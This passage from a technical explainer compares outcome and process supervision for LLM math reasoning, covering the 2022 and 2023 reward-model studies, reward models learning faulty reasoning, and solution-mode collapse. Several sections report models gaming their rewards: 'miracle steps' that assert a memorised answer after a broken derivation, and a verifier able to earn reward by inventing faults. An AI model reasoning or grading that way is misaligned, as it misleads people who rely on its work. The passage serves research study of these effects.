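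In the best-known result, outcome and process supervision gave similar final-answer error: 23.5% for outcome and 22.3% for process with voting, and 16.6% and 14.8% with an ORM. With 1,319 test problems, chance alone could produce gaps of this size. But neither comparison involves human step labels. Both compare a few-shot model trained on final answers with SFT, which counts as process supervision because the model learns every step of a human-written solution. The result shows that a model can reach similar accuracy when humans provide only the final answer to each problem, which takes one to four tokens, instead of a full solution, which takes hundreds.

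Only two comparisons in the table test the step labels themselves. When choosing among the SFT model's solutions, the PRM had an error of 14.1% and the ORM 14.8%, a difference of nine problems. When the reward model also guided training, the errors were 12.9% for the PRM and 12.7% for the ORM.

Trace error differed more. With voting, it was 19.8% after few-shot final-answer training and 11.4% after SFT. Choosing with an ORM instead of voting lowered these to 12.4% and 4.4%, and also using the ORM during training lowered the few-shot model's trace error to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires process-based feedback or a reward model that imitates it. Their statement that models trained directly on final answers did no better than 12.4% is true only of the few-shot models. When the same training followed SFT, trace error with an ORM was 3.7%, about as low as any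 in the table. Final-answer training therefore did little harm to sound reasoning the model had already learned from people, at least over the five rounds of this experiment.

### How far the raters agreed

The ranges in the table show how uncertain trace error is. The lower figure counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found a wrong step, and the upper figure counts it if either did. For the few-shot model with final-answer training and an ORM, the range is 2.1% to 22.8%, or about 4 to 46 of 200 solutions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34 in these evaluations. It was 0.915 on the training labels, because a solution with a wrong answer usually contains an obvious mistake.

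This uncertainty affects some conclusions more than others. With voting, few-shot final-answer training had a higher trace error than SFT at both ends of the range. But the drop from 12.4% to 5.5%, the main evidence that training on ORM scores improves reasoning, becomes a rise from 2.1% to 2.6%, or from about four solutions to five, if an error counts only when both raters find it. The whole improvement is in solutions to which only one rater objected, which fell from about 40 to 12. The objections are therefore probably not random, though they may reflect clumsy wording as much as faulty mathematics. The paper prints five randomly chosen solutions with trace errors, including one that its authors consider correct and that a rater had rejected because of a blank line.

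Trace error is also harder to interpret for newer models. They write long chains and often correct themselves, but a mistake counts even if the model later fixes it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds that most wrong steps in such chains are not used to derive the final answer.

### An answer-trained model that checks steps

The ORM was trained only on final-answer labels, but surprisingly, its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. The comparison used 913 steps from 162 solutions outside the training set.

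Some disagreement between an outcome reward model's (ORM's) predictions and its training labels is unavoidable. Suppose a chain correctly finds that Tyrion uses 6 masks a day, then adds 2 instead of multiplying. The ORM label for the first step is "incorrect" because the final answer is wrong, while the human label is "correct". Nothing in the first step indicates the later mistake, so a well-trained ORM should predict success there, which matches the human label but not the ORM label.

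The last step is a stricter test because the whole solution is visible, so the two labels differ only when a faulty chain ends in the correct answer. The ORM's scores matched the human labels more closely than the final-answer labels, so it tended to reject such solutions even though its training data counted them as correct. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise sound steps than to work out the answer. This evidence is thin because it comes only from faulty chains with correct answers. The raters also labelled only problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, where a correct answer is more likely to be a fluke. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may depend on wrong steps seldom leading to the correct answer, as in mathematics.

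More recent work supports the finding, with caveats. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write an assessment of a solution, label each step, and then judge whether the answer was right. The reward depended only on that last judgement. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step or confirm that there is none, the model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels scored 56.5, but it used an older base model and gave scores without writing an assessment.

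The gain from training depended on the written assessment. In a related model, training raised the score by 13.9 points with the assessment and by 0.7 without it. Two other methods that learn step scores from final answers, without written reasoning, scored only 41.5 and 45.3, and both did best on the grade-school problems. The ORM from 2022 wrote no reasoning either, so its skill at checking steps may have depended on easy problems. The effect was also unstable in one model, whose step labels got worse while it kept getting better at judging answers.

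### Competition problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues compared only reward models, using one fixed generator to write all the solutions. They had fine-tuned the generator from the base version of GPT-4 to put each step on its own line. They judged each reward model by the accuracy of its best-of-N selections on MATH. The PRM score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct.

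Raters marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. The data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels, 81 times as many as the 2022 experiment had, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get enough problems, the team moved 4,500 of the MATH test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500.

Raters for *PRM800K* stopped labelling a solution at its first mistake. In one example from the repository, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps describe the plan, and the rater marked them neutral. The third step wrongly factorises 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000, so the rater marked it negative. The next ten steps correctly factorise 20! but have no labels. In the 2022 experiment, all ten would have counted as incorrect.

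Stopping at the first mistake also makes the comparison with outcome labels cleaner. If a solution is entirely correct, both labels give the same information. If it contains a mistake, both show that there is one, and the step labels add only its location.

The team mostly showed raters *convincing wrong-answer* solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, because a PRM learns little from obviously wrong solutions. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. The team retrained the PRM several times during data collection and used each new version to choose the next solutions.

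With 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, the ORM for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. The PRM's lead over the ORM was 29 of the 500 problems, and it grew with the number of solutions.

The team also tested the same reward models on recent American exams, with 100 solutions per question. These were AP exams, which high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions.

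| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam, although its lead over the ORM on the AMC questions was only three or four problems. On the three AP exams, the ORM did worse than majority voting, and much of the PRM's lead there came from the ORM transferring badly to unfamiliar questions. The 2022 reward models showed no such difference. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, the SFT model's error was 65.4% with the ORM and 67.7% with the PRM.

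In its 2023 announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI described them as a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. OpenAI regarded process supervision as safer because it rewards reasoning that people approve of, and here it also performed better. OpenAI limited this claim to mathematics. The announcement's statement that OpenAI trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" is easy to misread, because the labels trained the reward model and the generator never received rewards for its steps.

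### A model in place of the raters

Lightman and colleagues point out two confounds in the comparison of the large models. First, the PRM learned mostly from convincing solutions with wrong answers, while the ORM learned from 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, about ten times as many in total. Training the ORM on the PRM's data would also have been unfair, because so few of those solutions had correct answers. Second, the ORM's labels were sometimes misleading, because a faulty chain with a correct answer counted as correct.

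Removing these confounds with human raters would have cost too much, so the team used the large PRM as the labeller for much smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute. They drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways. The garbled mask chain from earlier, which reaches 12 by way of two days in a day, shows the difference:

- A final-answer check labels the whole solution correct.
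- Outcome supervision from the large PRM labels the whole solution incorrect, because one of its steps is wrong.
- Process supervision from the large PRM labels the first calculation correct and the second incorrect, and stops there.

The large PRM labeled a step wrong if it gave the step more than a 20% probability of being wrong. The team set this low threshold because the PRM tended to score steps too favorably.

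With 500 solutions to choose from, process supervision did best at every training-set size. With 200 training solutions per problem, outcome supervision from the large PRM came second and final-answer checking last. All three methods labeled the same solutions, so the gap between process and outcome supervision from the PRM measures the value of knowing where the first mistake is, and the gap between PRM outcome supervision and final-answer checking measures the harm done by faulty chains with correct answers.

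The fairer outcome baseline depends on the question. Lightman and colleagues prefer outcome labels from the PRM because they think MATH has unusually many faulty chains with correct answers, while Uesato and colleagues assumed the opposite about mathematics. Later counts vary with the data. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), for example, 66 of 996 correct answers came with reasoning that scored poorly on the paper's measure of reasoning quality. For a developer who has only an answer key, final-answer checking is the realistic alternative, and process supervision beat it by more than it beat the baseline with PRM labels.

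The experiment isolates the form of the labels, but it has limits. The small models were learning to imitate a large one, and step labels pass on more of the large model's judgement per solution than a single verdict does. A model's labels may also be more consistent than those of human raters. Finally, the comparison holds the number of solutions fixed, not the labelling effort. Checking final answers takes almost no effort, whereas the rater in the 20! example spent more than four and a half minutes on one solution.

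The team used the same set-up to test the selection of convincing wrong-answer solutions. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. In the training sets, 80% of the solutions were the wrong-answer ones that the PRM rated most convincing, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. From the slopes of the learning curves, the team estimates that this method is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. The estimate leaves out the repeated retraining of the small PRM that was part of the PRM800K procedure, because retraining proved unstable in this test and brought no further gain.

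### Why the results differ

The experiments are most comparable where an ORM and a PRM each choose among solutions from the same model. The PRM does better in both, and only the size of its advantage differs.

| | GSM8K, 2022 | MATH, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with human step labels | 1,560 | 75,000 |
| Average step labels per solution | 6 | 11 |
| Starting point of the PRM | the trained ORM | a GPT-4 base model |
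| Solutions to choose from | 96 | 1,860 |
| Final-answer error, ORM | 14.8% | 27.6% |
| Final-answer error, PRM | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| Reduction in error | 5% | 21% |
| Did people check the chosen solutions' reasoning? | yes | no |

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of labels. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better as the number of labelled solutions grew. The 2022 experiment fits this pattern, since it compared 1,560 step-labelled solutions with the roughly 683,000 used to train an ORM.

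Difficulty could also matter, because it makes credit assignment harder for the reward model. If 19 of 20 solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that another one is wrong adds little information compared with learning that it was sound until step 7. Longer solutions also have more places where the mistake could be. But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because when Lightman and colleagues divided their test problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them, the PRM led in every group, including the easiest.

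A later test gives some further support to the idea that the number of labels matters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained ORMs and PRMs from the same base models on PRM800K. The PRMs were better at choosing among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, so an advantage can appear on easy problems when there are enough step labels. However, training on PRM800K put the ORMs at a disadvantage because most of its solutions are wrong, which is why Lightman and colleagues had avoided using it for both. On questions from 14 subjects, with step labels written by another model, the ORMs and PRMs performed about equally well.

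Lee and colleagues also found a weakness in stopping at the first mistake. In 15.3% of the ProcessBench solutions, a step is wrong but the final answer is correct. PRMs were particularly poor at predicting that these answers were correct, and they did worse with a 7-billion-parameter base model than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, while ORMs improved. A PRM trained this way learns that a chain cannot recover from a mistake. That assumption is reasonable for six-step solutions but poor for models that check their own work.

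The clearest differences in the 2022 experiments were in trace error, which Lightman and colleagues did not measure. Their 78.2% figure depends only on whether the final answer was correct. If the PRM also chose more solutions with sound reasoning, as its training should encourage, comparing final answers understates its advantage.

### What neither experiment tested

Neither experiment used step labels in a policy gradient. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the generator with reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues trained their solvers with expert iteration, which only imitates selected solutions. It never directly lowers the probability of a wrong step, and it gives every token of a selected solution the same weight, even when a PRM chose the steps one by one.

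The 2022 experiment offers one indirect comparison of the reward models as training signals. When each trained model wrote a single solution, always taking the most probable next token, the final-answer error was 41.1% after SFT alone. Further training lowered it to 35.0% with final answers, 34.4% with the PRM and 31.2% with the ORM. The PRM did worse than the ORM, although it had been slightly better at choosing finished solutions. The step-by-step search may explain this, rather than the step labels. In preliminary tests, Uesato and colleagues found that all 96 candidates for a step often contained the same mistake, so the PRM had no good step to choose.

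The two teams' results show that a reward model can learn more from a solution when the labels locate the mistake. Neither team measured gradient variance, so the results don't show whether rewarding individual steps makes a policy-gradient estimate less noisy.

Human labels also differ from the step credits that would reduce this noise without changing the expected gradient. Raters approve routine steps that would get no credit, and they reject false statements even when the errors do not make the correct answer less likely. Using human labels as step rewards would therefore change both what the model learns to do and how noisy its gradient is.

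## Which chains the outcome reward reinforces

Baselines, better allocation of rollouts and exact step credits reduce noise in the gradient estimate, but even the exact gradient reinforces faulty chains that end in the correct answer. Among sound chains, it can also favour those the model already writes most often.

### Two correct chains and a wrong one

Suppose a model has three ways of answering the mask problem. It counts by the day with probability 0.3 and by the outing with probability 0.1, and both give 12. With probability 0.6 it writes a chain that ends in a wrong answer. Each chain has its own logit, as in the K-chain model. The success probability is $p = 0.4$, and its derivative with respect to the logit of chain $k$ is $\pi_k(R_k - p)$, where $\pi_k$ is the chain's probability:

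$$0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06, \qquad 0.6 \times (-0.4) = -0.24.$$

The two correct chains have the same advantage, 0.6, but the model samples the first chain three times as often as the second, so the first chain's logit rises three times as much. After a step of size one, the ratio of their probabilities rises from 3 to $3e^{0.18-0.06}$, or about 3.4. The success probability rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

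Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that in general under GRPO, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct solutions is proportional to the difference between their probabilities, so a lead grows faster the larger it gets. The table shows the three-chain example trained on the exact gradient in very small steps. The last column is the effective number of correct chains, which is the exponential of the entropy of their relative shares and would be 2 if the model used both correct chains equally.

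| Success probability | Counting by the day | Counting by the outing | Ratio | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 24 | 1.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.013 | 74 | 1.07 |

The objective does not require the model to concentrate on one method, since a model that always counts by the day and one that alternates between the two methods both have a success probability of 1. The concentration comes from the gradient update, and other kinds of update need not produce it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyse an update that changes each chain's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. The probabilities of both correct chains then grow by the same factor, and their ratio stays at 3 apart from random drift caused by sampling.

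Larger groups slow that drift, but they don't stop the systematic growth in the table. When Lochab and colleagues simulated a small model with one logit per output and equal starting probabilities, GRPO still converged on a single correct output, and which one was random. A chain that becomes rare also receives few updates of its own, because few groups contain it.

Language models fit neither analysis exactly, because their chains share parameters. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports that GRPO rarely reinforced low-probability correct solutions, but attributes this to the optimizer rather than to GRPO's objective. How strongly a real model concentrates must therefore be measured.

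### When the common chain is faulty

If the chain with probability 0.3 is instead the garbled one, in which a day contains two days, the reward is the same, so the logit updates are too. The garbled chain's logit rises by 0.18 and the sound chain's by 0.06. The sound chain produces 25% of correct answers at the start, 23% after one step, and 4% once the model is right 99% of the time.

There is a serious argument that outcome training favours sound reasoning anyway. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, start from the assumption that sound chains reach the correct answer more often than unsound ones. Let $c$ be the probability that a chain is sound, $\alpha$ the success rate of sound chains and $\beta$ that of unsound ones. The average reward is $c\alpha + (1-c)\beta$. Subtracting it gives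 the expected advantage of each type, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

$$\text{sound: } (1-c)(\alpha - \beta), \qquad \text{unsound: } -c(\alpha - \beta).$$

If $\alpha > \beta$, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily raises the probability of sound reasoning.

The three-chain example satisfies their assumption. The sound chain always succeeds, so $\alpha = 1$. Unsound chains have a total probability of 0.9, of which 0.3 belongs to the garbled chain that reaches the correct answer, so $\beta = 1/3$. The expected advantage is +0.6 for sound chains and −0.067 for unsound ones. But the unsound average combines the garbled chain, with an advantage of +0.6, and the chain with the wrong answer, with −0.4, and training suppresses only the chain with the wrong answer. The probability of sound reasoning rises at first, but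 it is back at 0.10 when the success probability reaches 0.90, and it keeps falling after that. Even under the update that preserves ratios, it would level off at 0.25, and the garbled chain would still produce three quarters of the correct answers.

The argument is more convincing across many problems than on one. The faulty rule that solved 2x + 4 = 10 gives a wrong answer for 2x + 6 = 10. Because the model uses the same parameters for both problems, penalizing the rule on the second should make it less likely on the first too. This works only if the training set contains enough problems on which the faulty rule fails.

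### Grading the chains during training

To test the prediction, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after outcome training. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ attempts answers correctly. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its chain is also accurate and complete. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model graded every chain several times, and the researchers checked by hand some of its grades on the hardest problems.

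On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the untrained model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k as the number of attempts grew, then overtook it. On the stricter measure, which also requires a sound chain, the trained model stayed clearly ahead up to 1,024 attempts. Many of the untrained model's extra successes were therefore correct answers with faulty chains. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the untrained model soon found sound solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva Math, which includes many physics problems.

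With 1,024 attempts, one mistaken approval is enough to count a problem as solved. The trained model still scored highly when a chain had to pass every repeated grading, so such mistakes probably don't explain its lead over the untrained model. The requirement that a chain be complete could explain part of that lead if the untrained model leaves out steps without writing anything false.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training run and graded chains during training. Among rollouts with correct answers, the share with sound chains rose from the start, on both easy and hard training problems. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

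*FAPO* reports less progress. Before training, Qwen3-32B judged the reasoning to be flawed in 20–40% of correct rollouts from three models. During outcome training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share of correct rollouts stayed at about 30%. The share would stay flat if training left the ratios among correct chains unchanged, but a change in which problems the model solves could also keep it flat. Flawed successes were most common on problems the model rarely solved, so newly solved hard problems may have offset improvements on easier ones.

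In that experiment, treating flawed chains as failures gave higher final accuracy on AIME 2024 but slower gains at first. When a model can't yet write a fully sound solution, a flawed one with the correct answer may be the only success it can learn from.

The type of problem matters too. The problems in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) required probability calculations. A language model checked 80 solutions per difficulty level for errors. Outcome training of a 7-billion-parameter model reduced mistakes in derivation, copying and arithmetic, generally by more than fine-tuning on written chains did. Bad derivations presumably rarely produce the right probability, so the answer check catches most of them. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examines hard problems that models fail to learn despite occasional correct answers. GPT-5-mini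 graded the chains behind those answers, and their quality improved little during training.

### Answers that are easy to guess

In Wen and colleagues' formula, the difference in expected advantage between sound and unsound chains is $\alpha - \beta$, which shrinks when unsound chains often reach the correct answer. A blind guess, for example, succeeds half the time on a true-or-false question and a quarter of the time on a question with four options. If slips reduce the success rate of a sound but laborious calculation to 60%, and an unsound shortcut succeeds 80% of the time, the difference is negative and outcome training favours the shortcut.

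Models can guess answers much better than chance. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on final answers and then had it answer problems without any working. The correct answer was among its 64 most probable answers for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random numbers from that range would include the correct one 6.4% of the time.

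Such a model can write a derivation that doesn't lead to the correct result and then state that result anyway, which Mang and colleagues call a *miracle step*. The list included the answer 83% of the time for problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems where the model answered correctly with other kinds of flawed reasoning. They suspect the model had memorised many of the answers before the training, but note that the evidence is only a correlation.

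Human annotators classified 131 flaws, of which 21 were miracle steps. The most common type, with 34 cases, was performing an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. In another type, the model assumes something that turns out to be true, for example that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral. Checking the answer cannot catch either mistake when the omitted case doesn't change the result.

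These flaws made the model look much more capable than it was. It solved 57.9% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, but the share fell to 26.7% when a correct answer counted only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted the reasoning chain. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning raised the second figure to 62.6%. Gemini's verdicts agreed well with human experts' verdicts. Mang and colleagues do not report the same comparison for the model before training, so the gap shows that outcome training left many flaws in place but does not show that it created them.

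Sometimes the chain hardly affects the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by cutting off chains at every point and checking how much the probability of the final answer changed. They also tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the chain without seeing the question. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle, the chain's influence on the answer fell on 19 of them, and the second model's ability to work out the answer fell on 17.

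On the puzzles where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning. If the model can get the answer without the chain, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, and the reward has almost no effect on what the chain contains. Both measures rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Fine-tuning on a small set of good chains beforehand also raised them.

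*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) looks for guesses in another way, by restarting the model 90% of the way through the thinking in a correct rollout. Some of the continuations ended in wrong answers, which the paper takes as a sign that some short rollouts were lucky guesses. However, a continuation from a sound chain could also go wrong if the last tenth contains a difficult calculation.

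### When the proof is the product

A proof problem states its conclusion in the question, so every attempt can end with that conclusion. Checking only the ending would make $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 1 and provide no signal. Training on numerical answers does not fully make up for this. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained that way still often write invalid proofs and also approve invalid proofs by others.

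*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compares final-answer accuracy with proof correctness, using more than 5,000 model-written proofs checked by people. On problems with a final answer, also requiring a correct proof lowered accuracy by only 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3. Two models can therefore differ much more in the soundness of their reasoning than in their final answers.

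Shao and colleagues replaced the answer check with a trained verifier. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then predict its score. Its reward was one minus the absolute difference between its prediction and the mathematicians' score.

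This reward had the same weakness as a final-answer check. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while listing faults that weren't there. The team trained a second model to judge whether the listed faults were real, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The second model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

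The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof writer with GRPO. With a lot of computation at test time, the resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. Rewarding whole proofs can therefore work, but without a matching run that rewarded final answers instead, we can't tell how much of the success came from the reward.

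### One attempt and many attempts

The best-known evidence that outcome training narrows a model's range comes from pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares several families of models before and after outcome training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when $k$ was large. The paper concludes that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the original models. Wen and colleagues' results weaken this evidence, because some of the original models' extra successes probably came from faulty chains.

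Pass@k is also an indirect measure of variety. For a single problem it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, which depends only on the success probability $p$. If a model stops counting by the outing and always counts by the day, pass@k on the mask problem does not fall. Pass@k falls only if the success probability drops on some problem, such as one that only the abandoned method solved.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes another cause, in which training commits the model to a single answer. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its average score is 35% with one attempt and 98% with 32 attempts (pass@32). If training makes it always give its most common answer, and that answer is right on the first problem and wrong on the second, one-attempt accuracy rises to 50% and pass@32 falls to 50%, without any change in the variety of correct chains.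 The paper attributes this effect to small groups, which often contain no correct rollout on the harder problem, so more rollouts per group would help in this case.

Reinforcement learning does not always lower pass@k at large $k$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But in its method a teacher guides the model on problems at the edge of the model's ability, so some of the new solutions may have come from the teacher.

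d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured variety directly. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task, including graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles and algebra, and a program identifies which solution the model found. Their measure is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions. In the three-chain example it starts at 0.375, and it is 0.08 when the model is right 99% of the time.

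When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on five kinds of task with each of three outcome-based algorithms, the variety of its solutions fell in 14 of the 15 cases. On the Python tasks, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training with Dr. GRPO it did so for as few as 22. In some tasks, such as graph colouring, the alternatives are different valid answers, while the arithmetic and algebra tasks are closer to the case where many chains lead to the same answer.

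The same team tested seven leading models from 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but 95.1% of pairs of correct answers to the same problem were identical. Even with 512 attempts per problem, it missed many known solutions. The result does not show that outcome rewards caused this repetition, because these models have been through many kinds of training and the researchers had no earlier versions to compare.

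### Spreading probability over correct chains

One remedy is to change how much credit each correct rollout receives. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) points out that under GRPO, a solution form's total credit is proportional to how often it appears in the group. For example, if three of ten rollouts count by the day, one counts by the outing and six are wrong, each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.6 before normalisation. Counting by the day then gets 1.8 in total and counting by the outing gets 0.6. Dividing the total of 2.4 equally between the two methods would give each 1.2. In the three-chain model, the ratio of their probabilities would then stay at 3. To reduce that ratio, the rarer method would need more than half of the credit.

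*Rewarding the Unlikely* ranks the rollouts in a group by probability and reduces the reward for the more probable correct ones by up to 25%. This avoids having to judge which rollouts use the same strategy, but a rollout can also be improbable because it is long or oddly worded. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) groups rollouts by their high-level strategy and gives more weight to correct ones with rare strategies. It reports consistent gains in pass@k, though mistakes in the grouping can distort the reward.

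Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, penalizes uneven probabilities among the correct rollouts. On AIME 2024, it improved pass@64 by up to 10 percentage points while keeping one-attempt accuracy competitive.

*FlowRL* (2025) changes the objective. A follow-up, *GFlowRL* (2026), describes this as sampling responses in proportion to their reward instead of maximising reward. In the three-chain example, if both correct chains have a reward of 1 and the wrong one has 0, the target probabilities would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. *FlowRL* reports an average improvement of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on mathematics benchmarks.

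A KL penalty for moving away from the original model, which many training runs already include, is a weaker safeguard. With a penalty of strength $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the best distribution multiplies each chain's original probability by $e^{R/\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and rescales. Two chains with the same reward keep their original ratio, but strategies usually differ in how often they succeed. If one succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, a penalty strength of 0.01 multiplies their ratio by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that when the difference in reward is large enough relative to the penalty, nearly all the probability goes to one strategy.

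These remedies mostly work on what the current model samples, so a solution that has become very rare gets little help. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore store one correct example of each solution found during training and keep training on all of them equally. Compared with Dr. GRPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, one version of their method raised pass@8 by 90% and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. Part of the gain may come from the algorithm they built it on, which is newer than Dr. GRPO. Several other remedies, including UCPO, helped on some of the tasks but not consistently. Their method also needs a program that can tell solutions apart, which ordinary mathematics problems don't have.

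None of these methods checks whether a chain is sound. If the rare chain is the garbled one, a bonus for rarity makes it more common, and *FlowRL*'s target would raise it to half of all rollouts. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines collapse using only chains that have both a correct answer and valid reasoning, so a model that stops writing the garbled chain loses no variety under that definition.

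## Step rewards inside reinforcement learning

An answer check gives the garbled mask chain the same reward as a sound one, and it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A PRM scores each step, so it could in principle correct both problems during training. Whether it does depends on what the scores measure and how the training algorithm combines them.

### Labelling steps without people

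Human labels are too slow and expensive to collect for every new version of a model, so most researchers label steps automatically.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled each step of a solution by sampling eight continuations from that point with a 7-billion-parameter model. A *hard* label is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, while a *soft* label is the share of continuations that reach it. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. When they checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand, hard labels based on four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter model were right 86% of the time, and accuracy fell with more continuations.

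Suppose a step is wrong, but the model recovers from it 10% of the time. The chance that at least one continuation reaches the right answer, giving the step a hard label of 1, is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. The same probabilities apply to a sound step on a problem so hard that the model finishes it only 10% of the time. Sampling measures only a step's value, meaning the model's chance of reaching the right answer from there, and this is the same in both cases, so no number of continuations can distinguish the two steps.

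A language model can also act as a judge that reads the problem and solution and marks each step right or wrong. These labels measure correctness, but the judge's mathematical ability limits their accuracy.

The third source of labels is a pair of language models. *Implicit* step rewards, which *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced, come from a trained model $\pi_\phi$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The score of a whole rollout is

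$$r = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that this score is high for rollouts with correct answers and low for the others. The training needs only final-answer labels, but the sum automatically provides a reward for each token.

In the ideal case, with enough of the reference model's own rollouts and a flexible enough model, $\pi_\phi$ would become the reference model restricted to its successful rollouts, which is the posterior described earlier. By Bayes' rule, a step that changes the reference model's success probability from $V_{t-1}$ to $V_t$ would receive a reward of $\beta \log(V_t/V_{t-1})$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the step "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day", which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, receives +0.03, and the step "3 + 2 = 5 masks a day", which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05, receives −0.12. Implicit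 rewards therefore also measure changes in value rather than correctness. In the 2024 experiments, additional training on step-level data did not improve the implicit PRM.

Some methods label steps by whether the final answer was correct instead of estimating each step separately. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes FreePRM this way, and Uesato and colleagues did much the same for their ORM in 2022.

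### The Qwen team's comparison

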